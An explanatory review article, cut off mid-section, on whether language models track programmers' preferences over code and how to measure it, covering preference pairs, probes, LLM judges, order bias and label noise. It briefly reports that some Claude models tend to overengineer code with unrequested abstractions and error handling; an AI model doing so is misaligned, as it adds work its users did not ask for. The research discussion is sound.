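# Do language models represent human preferences over code, and how should such understanding be measured?

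## What it would mean for a model to understand what programmers prefer

Two pieces of code can give identical results, and the programmers who have to read and maintain them will still prefer one. A code preference is a person's choice of one piece of code over another for the same task. Language models now write a lot of the code that people review, so researchers have started to ask whether the models track these preferences and how to tell.

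Take a shop whose software needs a function that adds up the prices in an order. Here is a compact version:

```python
def order_total(items):
    return sum(item.price for item in items)
```

And here is a guarded one, which does the same job with defensive checks (code that tests for bad input before using it) and comments:

```python
def order_total(items):
    # Make sure we received some items
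    if items is None:
        raise ValueError("items must not be None")
    # Start the total at zero
    total = 0
    # Go through the items one by one
    for item in items:
        # Make sure the item has a price
        if item.price is None:
            raise ValueError("item has no price")
        total += item.price
    return total
```

Both versions pass the same tests, which check that an empty order costs 0 and that an order of three items costs the sum of their prices. The reviewer accepts only the compact version. Other parts of the program already guarantee that every order exists and every item has a price, so the checks in the longer version can never be triggered, and its comments only repeat the code below them. A different reviewer might well prefer the longer version, and no test would prove either reviewer wrong.

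### Language models, hidden states and coding agents

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words, or fragments of words or code) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a function, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Any property of the guarded function that affects the next token, whether its length, its checks or the likelihood that a reviewer will complain, has to be represented in these vectors in some form.

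A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase over many steps. OpenAI's *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes one called Codex, which reads and edits files and runs commands, including tests and linters (tools that flag suspect or badly formatted code). Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's agent Claude Code, contrasts the agent with a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits. An agent keeps working while its user watches or goes away, so it can choose between compact and guarded code many times before anyone reads the result.

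A model could have learned something about the reviewer's taste in two main places. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) says that code models draw on sources such as GitHub, where programmers publish their projects, and Stack Overflow, where they ask and answer questions. This material contains many hints about what programmers like, because they argue about comments and rewrite each other's functions. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) treats a project's history as a natural record of preference, since software mostly changes for the better and the version after an edit is often the one people wanted. But pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, so a model that has seen a million compact functions and a million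 guarded ones learns to continue both, without being trained to favour the kind that reviewers accept.

Preference training comes later and does favour one kind of code. Developers collect people's choices between answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what people chose. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) compares two ways of doing this for code. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the chosen code relative to the rejected code. The paper's scenarios include some with a checkable best answer, such as correctness and security, and some without one, such as conciseness and complexity, where it assumes that humans prefer concise code. The shop's reviewer fits that assumption, but if the people who supplied the choices had liked thorough comments, the same procedure would have taught the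 model to write the guarded version. OpenAI's addendum makes the broader claim that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) taught the model behind Codex to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The addendum's statement describes the aim of the training without giving a measurement of how well it worked.

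### Preference pairs and the chance level

Most tests in this field start from a preference pair, which consists of a task, two candidate pieces of code, and a label marking the one a person preferred. The order function, its two versions and the reviewer's verdict make one such pair. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) write it as (x, A, B, w), where x is the context, A and B are the candidates, and w is −1 or 1 depending on which one the human chose. Preference classification means predicting w from x, A and B. A model can do this by answering in words or without generating any text. For example, the classifier that Liu and colleagues trained takes the task and both candidates as input and picks whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" it gives the higher probability.

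With two candidates and no ties, chance accuracy is 50%. Any predictor that ignores the code has this expected accuracy, as long as the preferred candidate comes first in half of the pairs. If it answers "A", meaning the first candidate, with probability q, it is right on a share q of the pairs where A is preferred and 1 − q of the rest, so its accuracy is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. If the preferred code came first in 70% of the pairs, a model that always answered "A" would score 70% without using the code. Liu and colleagues shuffle the order evenly to prevent this.

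The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. Some researchers show each pair twice, with the order swapped, and give credit only when the model picks the preferred code both times. Guessing at random each time then earns credit on 25% of the pairs. If the researchers discard pairs where the two answers conflict, random guessing scores 50% on the rest.

Small samples also make scores harder to interpret. Mittal and colleagues use about 500 pairs for each kind of coding task they study, and on 500 pairs random guessing would score between roughly 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. A score clearly above that range rules out guessing but little else. Always picking the shorter function, for example, gives the right answer on the reviewer's pair without any understanding of what she prefers.

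### Recognition, encoding and action

"The model understands the preference" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

- Recognition: someone shows the model both functions and asks which one the reviewer will accept, and it picks the compact one.
- Encoding: as the model processes the functions, its hidden states carry the information that the reviewer would accept one and reject the other.
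- Action: someone asks for a function that totals an order, with no word about style, and the model writes the compact one.

Philosophers require more for "understanding" than recognition, encoding and action. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a tiered account to replace the yes-or-no debate. The three-way split used here is cruder than their account, but it matches the experiments that people run on code.

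The easiest case to imagine is recognition without action, where the model picks the compact function whenever it is offered both but writes the guarded one when left to itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes several kinds of "generation-verification gaps", where models are better at checking outputs than at producing them. One kind is aesthetic. People can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it, and language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. The gap in the order function example probably has a different cause. Any current model can write a one-line sum, so if it writes fifteen lines instead, the likely cause is habit.

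Anthropic's documentation for users offers some evidence of such a habit. *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "have a tendency to overengineer" by adding files, abstractions and flexibility that nobody asked for. It suggests adding an instruction to the prompt that tells the model to comment only where the logic isn't obvious and to leave out error handling for situations that cannot arise. This closely matches the shop reviewer's complaint. If the instruction works, the model was already able to write code the way she likes it, but had to be told to do so. The guide doesn't report how often the instruction works, and Anthropic has since released several newer models.

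A model may also write the version programmers prefer but fail to pick it in a comparison. It may write the compact function to match the rest of the file, then choose the guarded one when asked to compare the two because it looks more careful. *RankAlign* (2025) treats answering a question and judging a proposed answer as distinct problems, and points out that a model can fail at either while succeeding at the other. Its questions are short and have answers of a few words (whether a poodle is a mammal, for instance), so it applies to code style only by analogy. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) raises a related concern about tests that offer a fixed set of options. These tests measure the ability to tell answers apart, while people use models to generate answers, and the format lets a model find the right option by a shortcut. When comparing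 two versions of code, a model could take the obvious shortcut of judging by length.

Encoding, as defined above, requires only that a model's activations carry information about a property. Researchers usually look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the property from the hidden states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a system represents a property. These include both carrying the information and using it for the task at hand.

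A probe may be able to tell from the hidden states which functions the reviewer would accept, while the model still picks the guarded version when asked, and writes it, because its later layers don't use that information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this for grammatical properties such as parts of speech by removing the information from the hidden states and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. It found that how well a probe reads a property is a poor guide to whether the model relies on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the hidden state that belonged to the objects, but altering those parts no longer changed the model's answer. In middle layers, altering them changed the answer even though probes could recover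 little information about the count.

A probe may also have picked up something other than the preference. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting the specific word. With the two order functions, the probe could be detecting length or the presence of the word `raise`.

Recognition requires encoding in one sense. The model computes its answer from its hidden states, so if it reliably picks the compact function, those states must contain something that distinguishes the two functions by the time it answers. But that information may appear only once the question is asked. While the model reads the functions, or writes one of its own, its hidden states might hold nothing about reviewers. Action requires even less. Training can give a model a habit of writing short functions, and the habit will please this reviewer even if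 nothing in the model represents what she wants.

### Human preferences and the model's own tendencies

Many experiments confuse a model's predictions of what people prefer with its own preferences. Asking which piece of code a reviewer will accept calls for a prediction about a person, but asking which is better may only reveal the model's own preference. A model could predict the reviewer's choices perfectly while preferring the other option itself, or it could share her preferences by coincidence.

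Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) show in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* that a model can prefer one coding style when it reads descriptions and the opposite style when it reads code. They built 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ along one axis, such as the amount of commenting. They asked 13 models to choose first between descriptions ("minimal commenting" or "extensive commenting") and then between the snippets themselves. GPT-5 mini's two choices matched only 25% of the time when the questions came in separate sessions. Random choices would match half the time, so this looks more like a tendency to reject in code the style it favours in descriptions than like noise.

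Some open models looked far more consistent, but only because they chose by position. Qwen3-8B matched its own stated choice 90% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never picked the same option in its new position. Its tendency to choose by position is real and stable, but has no bearing on code.

This ambiguity also applies to an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. In one code-editing example from Mittal and colleagues, a developer chose the response with more comments and less robust error handling, and the judge chose the other. The judge's choice alone doesn't show whether it mistook what the developer wanted or applied a preference of its own.

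Changing whose preferences the model has to predict would help distinguish a model that represents what reviewers want from one that merely tends to choose certain code. For example, the prompt could say that the order function will run in a payment system whose maintainers insist on checking every input. The first model should then predict that the maintainers will accept the version that checks its inputs, while the second will keep choosing whatever it chose before.

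### Why the answer matters for coding agents

If a model recognizes the code programmers prefer better than it writes it, a developer can have the model write several versions of a function, have a judge pick the best, and train the model towards those picks. This works to the extent that the judge's picks match people's. If the judge prefers defensive checks more than programmers do, training would push every function the model writes towards including them, while the judge's scores kept rising. Recognition alone might be enough for supervision, since a model that can predict a reviewer's objections could screen an agent's changes before the reviewer sees them. If a model encodes a preference but never shows it in its choices or its code, developers could use that preference only by reading the model's hidden states.

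The gap between working code and acceptable code is large enough to matter in practice. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 pull requests written by AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that uses automated tests to grade solutions. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the strictness and inconsistency of reviewers, who accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already merged.

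Only some of the refusals were about taste. Some were for verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards, and others were for patches that broke something else or failed to fix the issue. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

A high score on preference pairs also wouldn't show that an agent had closed the gap. Mokhova and colleagues treat choosing between two snippets, the task in their test, as a prerequisite for a good coding assistant, but they don't claim that a model that passes will be a competent agent.

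## What human preferences over code are, and how they are recorded

A code preference requires a person, a task and two pieces of code. Liu and colleagues also allow for a criterion for choosing, such as which code is faster, which is safer, or which the person would use. The criterion can change the answer. The shop's reviewer might call the guarded order function more robust and still refuse to have it in her codebase, so a label is hard to interpret without knowing what the person was asked.

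### Correctness, quality and a team's rules

Code is correct if it meets its specification, regardless of who reads it. A person can still prefer incorrect code, usually because she hasn't noticed the bug. Code quality is a looser judgement of how well code will hold up, including whether other people can read and change it. Quality influences preference but doesn't determine it. For example, a reviewer may prefer a mediocre patch that changes two lines to a cleaner one that changes forty.

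People have to follow their team's written rules even when they disagree with them. If the style guide required a comment in every function, the reviewer would have to send the compact version back, and it would be a mistake to infer that she likes comments. Code review decisions probably often mix personal preferences with team rules in this way. When Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers about commenting, modularity, complexity and readability, the answers indicated that company and project requirements influence all four.

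Some of what people care about in code is verifiable, meaning a tool can check it, such as whether the code passes its tests, how long it runs, or whether it contains a known vulnerability. A preference between two working pieces of code is subjective when no tool can settle which is better. A tool may still be able to measure the thing people disagree about, but even an exact measure of commenting doesn't settle how many comments the code should have. Mokhova and colleagues measure commenting as the number of commented lines divided by the total, which gives 4/13, or 31%, for the guarded order function and 0% for the compact one.

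A tool can measure which of two functions runs faster, but not whether the extra speed is worth twenty more lines of code. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* puts efficiency among the preferences without a verifiable best answer for a different reason: a faster solution may exist that nobody has found. This matters when training a model to write fast code, but not when comparing two existing functions.

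Preference labels also depend on whose preferences they record. Mokhova and colleagues include a pair of Fibonacci functions, one with few comments and one with many. Three experts rated their preference 5, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer few) to 5 (strongly prefer many). A model that learned the majority's preference for few comments would be wrong about the first expert.

A majority view can even fail to match anyone. Suppose that three reviewers have these tastes:

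- Ana wants few comments, no redundant checks and many small functions.
- Ben wants few comments, extra checks and one long function.
- Chloe wants many comments, no redundant checks and one long function.

Of three reviewers, two want few comments, two want no redundant checks, and two want one long function, but none wants all three. A model that followed the majority on each point would annoy every reviewer in one respect.

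### What each kind of record measures

Researchers mostly infer preferences over code from choices that people make while doing something else or are paid to make. Both kinds of choices also reflect things other than preference.

| Record | What the person does | What else can decide the label |
|---|---|---|
| Completion in an editor | Accepts one of two suggestions | Whether either suggestion is usable |
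| Edit in an editor | Picks one of two edits to highlighted code | Whether the edit did what the instruction asked |
| Chat vote | Picks one of two whole answers | The explanation around the code |
| Paid annotation | Compares two candidates under instructions | The annotator's training and the rating scale |
| Commit | Replaces old code with new code | Bug fixes and changed requirements |
| Pull request | Merges or refuses a single change | Whether the project wants the change at all |

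*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices from programmers at work. Its extension for the VS Code editor shows two completions from different models. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and the extension counts the keystroke as a vote. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. The main strength of this record is that programmers were choosing code for their own files. The researchers randomised the order of the completions, and they showed neither until both were ready so that a faster model couldn't gain votes by responding first.

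But a vote is recorded only when a programmer accepts one of the completions. Programmers who think both are bad keep typing, and people voted less often when the completions came slowly. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions in those three months, so the votes cover a small and self-selected part of its output. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that users considered both. Seven seconds is probably long enough to see whether a few lines look right, but not to test them. The votes also don't show whether the code was still in the file a week later.

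Much the same group collected choices between edits for *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The 458 users highlighted code, typed an instruction (sometimes just "fix this") and accepted 2,672 edits in total. The researchers wanted problems that automated tests could grade, so they dropped trivial and stylistic requests, such as adding a comment. They kept about 470 of just over 1,700 Python and JavaScript requests, could write tests for only 109, and translated those to make 540 problems. A model's score on EDIT-Bench therefore measures correctness rather than taste. The users' preferences are recorded in their votes, which Mittal and colleagues use as labels.

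Chat votes come from sites like Chatbot Arena, where people send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply. Voters judge the whole reply, including the prose. In Mittal and colleagues' data, the code in the median pair differs by 123 lines for chat, compared with 5 for completions and 9 for edits. A researcher can often guess why a programmer preferred one of two completions that differ by 5 lines, but a 123-line difference plus an explanation leaves too many possible reasons for the choice.

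The kind of record affects the conclusions people draw. Chi and colleagues ranked ten models by their Copilot Arena votes and compared this with other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena and no higher than 0.1 with most of the benchmarks based on fixed tasks. Ten models are too few for precise figures, but the votes seem to reflect something that the benchmarks don't measure. The votes also varied with the type of task. 31% of the possible comparisons between models shifted substantially between web development and algorithm problems, compared with 7% between Python and other languages.

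Paid annotators don't have to use the code they choose, but researchers can check their qualifications and give them time. Their employer can also affect the labels. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset in which code makes up 21.9% of the samples, annotators from Scale AI labelled the code and annotators from another company labelled the multilingual part. The multilingual annotators more often answered that one response was only "slightly better". The paper suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. The rating scale can affect the labels too. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral option, so experts with no preference still had to pick one response.

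Commits and pull requests are plentiful and don't require recruiting annotators, but neither is naturally a choice between two answers to the same task. A programmer who replaces a function may be responding to a new requirement, in which case the old version wasn't a worse answer to the same request. A maintainer who merges a pull request usually has no rival version to compare it with, so her decision shows only that the change was good enough for the project. To get a preference pair, a researcher would need two attempts at the same change, and would then have to separate rejections over style from rejections over bugs.

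### Preferences that a dataset can measure

A vote between two responses can't show whether people prefer a feature that both share. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this limit. It calls a feature a measurable preference of a dataset if the two responses in a pair differ on it, and an expressed preference if it also predicts which response people chose.

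To find the measurable preferences, they convert each response into an embedding (a vector that summarises the meaning of a text) and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed list, here about 4 out of 32. A language model puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". All of this happens without looking at the labels. Only then do they fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the features, holding the difference in length constant. The features recover about two thirds of the predictive signal that a trained reward model gets from the same data. (A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give an answer a numerical score.)

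Two of the seven datasets show how much preference data depends on the candidate replies. Annotators in both had the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four replies under a prompt asking for diverse values, and these differed in content. The PRISM votes couldn't reveal much about preferences over content because the replies rarely differed in it.

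Expressed preferences also need careful interpretation, because they are correlations. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centre or left-leaning. After looking at examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the labels might learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

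Movva and colleagues removed coding questions from their data because correctness may dominate people's choices there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results are therefore not direct evidence about code, but the distinction still applies. In the editor and chat records, models write both candidates. If every model adds needless checks, nearly every pair will have them on both sides, and programmers' dislike of them will barely show up in the votes. Commits and pull requests have an advantage here because they include code that people wrote.

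### How developers labelled CodePrefBench

CodePrefBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 1,364 pairs. People labelled 145 of them, and the labels for the other 1,219 come from tools: tests for correctness (660 pairs), counts of processor instructions for efficiency (352), and a static analyser, which scans code for known flaws without running it, for security (207).

To get those 145 pairs, the researchers started with 309 programming tasks. The model DeepSeek V2 wrote eight solutions to each, and the researchers took the two whose text differed most. Three developers labelled each pair, drawn from a team of 18 in which nearly all had more than two years of programming experience. Each developer chose the solution they would use, or skipped the pair if it was a tie. The researchers kept only the pairs where the three annotations didn't conflict, which was 47% of the original 309.

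This took longer than pressing Tab to accept a completion. Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task across the benchmark, so three developers spent 23.4 person-minutes per task. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at about $6.10 per task, assuming California's minimum wage.

The developers also labelled the pairs for which a tool had already determined the answer, so their labels can be checked against it. The score below uses the majority label of three developers and gives half credit when they were undecided. The split between undecided and wrong follows from the scores and uncertainty ranges in the paper.

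| Objective | Score | Unsolved (100 − score) | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 15.1% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 25.1% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 40.3% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers rarely chose the vulnerable code, although security looks like the worst result. They saw no difference in security on 73.9% of the pairs, and when they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time. They usually had an opinion on efficiency, but were wrong on a fifth of the pairs. Their reported confidence did not help identify these problems. They never reported low confidence on any objective, and they were "very" confident more often about security than about efficiency.

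So developers' choices are an unreliable substitute for a tool when a tool can give the answer. This doesn't show that their choices on the 145 preference pairs are unreliable, because there they were asked which solution they would use, and that question has no external answer to check their choices against.

Dropping ties and conflicts changes what the benchmark measures. Liu and colleagues began by asking which of two solutions a developer would use. The remaining pairs measure only whether a model can pick the developers' choice when the developers don't contradict each other. The filter tends to remove disagreements over taste. The best model in the paper matched 71.7% of the remaining labels, but a model could do well on these pairs without being able to identify the others as contested.

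The filter doesn't remove every contested pair either. If a share p of all developers prefers the first solution and there are no ties, three randomly chosen developers agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. When p is 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.008 = 52%, and the label matches the majority in over 98% of the surviving pairs. When developers are evenly split, three of them still agree 25% of the time, so the benchmark includes some of these pairs as if there were a consensus.

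### The agreement ceiling

Some labels are simply mistakes, because a person misread the code or pressed the wrong key. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, and a model identifies the person's true preference with probability a, independently of the mistakes in the labels. The model matches the label when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also matches when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, since with two candidates there is only one wrong answer to give. Therefore:

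measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e = 0.2 and a = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 74% of the time. A perfect model, with a = 1, scores 1 − e = 0.8. This is the agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy a predictor can reach given how often humans disagree about the labels.

Solving for a gives a = (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e), so how to interpret a score depends heavily on e. A measured accuracy of 74% implies a true accuracy of 90% if e is 0.2, but only 80% if e is 0.1.

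Researchers can estimate the error rate e by having two people label the same pairs. If both make independent mistakes at rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% when e is 0.2. By the same formula, the 83.2% agreement between two experts who relabelled votes for *BigCodeArena* (2025) would imply an e of about 0.09 and a ceiling of about 91%.

This assumes the mistakes are independent, which they may not be. If hurried annotators tend to choose longer code and the model does too, the model will match many of their mistakes, and its score will overstate how well it represents what they want. The score could even exceed the ceiling if the model predicts the errors.

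A deeper objection is that the formula assumes each pair has one true answer, but people sometimes disagree because they prefer different things. Suppose 80% of programmers prefer the compact order function, 20% prefer the guarded one, and each label comes from a random programmer who answers carefully. A model that always picks the compact function scores 80%, the same as the ceiling above, although nobody made a mistake. A model that was also told which programmer was choosing could score 100%.

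There is some evidence for differences of this sort, at least outside code. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary between annotators and found that annotators varied most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Learning each annotator's preference on this one feature from up to 16 conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

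For code, the usual agreement statistics don't show how much of the disagreement between raters is error. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports average Cohen's kappa values of 25.7 and 30.5 between people who scored generated code on two datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Values this low could come from careless raters or from careful raters with different standards. Showing each rater the same pair twice would help distinguish the two, because careless raters will often contradict themselves, while careful raters with unusual standards will mostly repeat their answers.

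Both kinds of disagreement limit the score of a model that doesn't know whose preference it is predicting. But a coding agent that works with one team for months could learn that team's tastes, so treating all disagreement as noise would set the target for its score too low.

### Preference and interest

People can also accurately report a preference for something that is bad for them in some way. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a case of this with coding agents. Fifty-four computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code and then extended it without the agent.

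The agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. They were at most slightly better at extending their code, and they did worse once the researchers controlled for how good the code was to begin with. The students preferred the agent to the chatbot even though they recognised that it weakened their understanding, but most liked the idea of switching between the two even more. One student reported rarely reviewing the agent's changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

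The students may still have chosen well, since finishing quickly is also in their interest, and for a throwaway website it may be the only thing that matters. They were choosing between tools rather than between two pieces of code, so the study doesn't directly test the labels described above.

In an exploratory analysis of the 27 agent users, those whose JavaScript file had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood their code better. This is a correlation in a small sample, and some students said that comments helped them see where to add new features. Still, it suggests why people's quick votes on code could differ from their later judgments, since they usually vote before they have tried to change the code.

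## Asking a model which code is better

If a model recognises what programmers prefer, it should be able to pick the preferred code from two candidates. Researchers test this by prompting the model to choose between them, which makes it an LLM judge. The method needs no training or access to hidden states, so it also works on commercial models.

### How the test works

With the two order functions, the test has five steps:

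1. Researchers write a prompt containing the task and any surrounding code from the file.
2. They add the compact function as response A and the guarded function as response B.
3. They ask which response is better and require the judge to answer A or B.
4. In a new session, they ask the same question with the two functions swapped.
5. They compare both answers with the reviewer's choice. She chose the compact function, so the right answers are A the first time and B the second.

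The wording of the question varies. In TRACE, their framework for evaluating judges, Mittal and colleagues ask the judge to explain its reasoning briefly before it answers, and tell it not to let the order or length of the responses influence its decision. Mokhova and colleagues ask which option the model would prefer and allow only a single letter in reply.

Neither prompt asks the model to predict what a particular developer chose. The TRACE prompt tells the judge to be as objective as possible, but the researchers score its answer against one developer's choice. The warning about length might lower the judge's score, because a judge that obeyed it would ignore length even when the developer rejected a completion for being too long.

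Some judges also fail to give a usable answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found that one general-purpose Qwen model answered in the required format only about 44% of the time, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. A small Qwen model specialised for code used the required format about 99% of the time. If researchers count unusable answers as errors, the general-purpose model will look bad at judging code, even though its main problem is following instructions.

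### Why researchers swap the order

Model judges often change their choice when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this on 1,120 pairs of answers to general questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs, a small Qwen3 model on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Random guessing between two options would be inconsistent on 50%, so Llama must have been choosing largely by position.

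Model judges also show order bias when comparing code, and the position they favor can depend on the task. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), judges pick the correct one of two solutions. Qwen3-32B judged code generation more accurately when the correct solution came first, but code repair more accurately when it came second. Researchers therefore can't use a judge's order bias on one task to correct its results on another.

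Mittal and colleagues report two accuracy scores for each judge. Order-consistent accuracy covers only the pairs where the judge's choice stays the same after the swap. They don't state how overall accuracy treats the other pairs, but their figures are consistent with counting them as errors.

GPT-5's results on code edits show how this works. It scores 40.8% overall, which is 204 of 500 pairs, and 53.4% on the order-consistent pairs. Since 204 is 53.4% of 382, GPT-5 must have given a valid and consistent answer on 382 pairs, or 76.4%. The same calculation comes out in whole pairs for 7 of the 11 judges that answer in words, which would be an unlikely coincidence under a different rule. In general:

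overall accuracy = share of pairs that survive the swap × order-consistent accuracy

For GPT-5 this is 0.764 × 0.534 = 40.8%. Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so GPT-5 does better than guessing even though it scores below 50%.

But that lead comes mostly from consistency. GPT-5 would have a fair chance of scoring 53.4% on the 382 pairs by guessing, because the 95% range around that score is about 48% to 58%. For edits, the table compares some of the judges with three rules that involve no understanding of code. The result for the last rule assumes that developers prefer the longer edit exactly half the time.

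| Judge or rule | Pairs that survive the swap | Order-consistent accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 53.4% | 40.8% |
| Skywork Critic (70B) | 57% | 56.1% | 32.0% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 50% | 52.2% | 26.0% |
| PairRM | 100% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Flip a coin for each answer | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always pick the first response | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Always pick the longer response | 100% | 50% | 50% |

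Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for judging, performs close to chance. PairRM, a small reward model whose choices don't depend on the order of the responses, has the highest overall accuracy of all 13 judges on edits. Yet it is wrong more often than right, and always picking the longer response would beat it. Ranking judges by overall accuracy is therefore a mistake without checking how much of the ranking is due to consistency.

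Most people who use a judge ask it only once per pair. If a judge changes its choice when the order is swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Its average accuracy when asked once is therefore its overall accuracy plus half the share of pairs where it switched. For GPT-5 on edits, this gives 40.8 + 11.8 = 52.6%, where chance is 50%. This assumes that all the discarded pairs were switches and not unusable answers.

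### How well judges predict developers' choices

Mittal and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models, four models trained as judges and two reward models. The labels came from developers using the editor extensions and chat site described earlier. For completions, the researchers kept only votes for the second suggestion, because a programmer who presses Tab to accept the first may not have looked at the second. If they had not swapped the order of suggestions, a judge that always answered B would have scored 100% on these pairs.

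The best order-consistent accuracies, each from a different judge, are 68.1% on completions, 56.1% on edits and 67.4% on chat, between 6 and 18 points above chance. Atla Selene 1, which scored highest on chat, kept its choice when the order was swapped on only 36% of the chat pairs, so its 67.4% applies only to those. The best of 13 scores also tends to be inflated by luck.

The researchers tested how well people could do by comparing annotators' majority choices with the original developers' choices on 30 examples per setting. The last two rows of the table use the estimated accuracy when a judge answers once, which is closer to what the annotators did.

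| | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' agreement with developers | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 95% range given 30 examples | 66–93% | 49–81% | 52–83% |
| Best overall accuracy of a judge | 60.8% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Annotators' lead over it | 22.5 points | 19.7 points | 12.4 points |
| Best accuracy when asked once (estimate) | 64.8% | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| Annotators' lead over it | 18.5 points | 13.2 points | 6.3 points |

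The paper reports that annotators lead by 15.9 points on edits, but the lead calculated from its scores is 19.7 points (66.7 − 47.0). No judge scored 50.8% on edits, which a 15.9-point lead would require.

Thirty examples of each type are too few to measure the annotators' leads over the judges well. The annotators agreed with the developer on 25 completions, 20 edits and 21 chat responses, so three different choices would have moved any of these percentages by 10 points. The annotators were probably better than the judges on completions, but the difference on chat could easily be chance.

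On edits, even the annotators may have been guessing, since the range includes 50%. The developers who supplied these labels knew what they were trying to build, and sometimes wrote instructions of only a couple of words. If other engineers can't tell which edit the developer wanted, a judge's low score on the same pairs is weak evidence that it fails to track programmers' preferences. This is an effect of the agreement ceiling, but 30 examples are too few to estimate that ceiling.

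Good results on other tests of judges didn't carry over. Skywork Critic scores 93.3% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, but ranks in the middle on completions. All 13 judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models might do better, but the problems with the labels and the scoring would remain.

### Which criteria judges weigh differently

Mittal and colleagues built a rubric of ten criteria for each setting to find out why judges and developers disagree. They had GPT-4o propose differences between the responses in 90 sampled pairs, asked three engineers to explain their own choices on 30 pairs, and used a model to merge the two sets of ideas. One criterion for completions, "explicitness and clarity", covers differences such as calling a variable `user_count` instead of `uc`.

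GPT-5.1 then scored every pair on every criterion. The score s is 1 if the second response meets the criterion better, −1 if the first does, and 0 if they are equal. GPT-5.1 scored each pair in both orders, and the researchers set the score to 0 if its answers conflicted. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the developers' choices, and a separate one to each judge's choices:

log-odds of choosing the second response = β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

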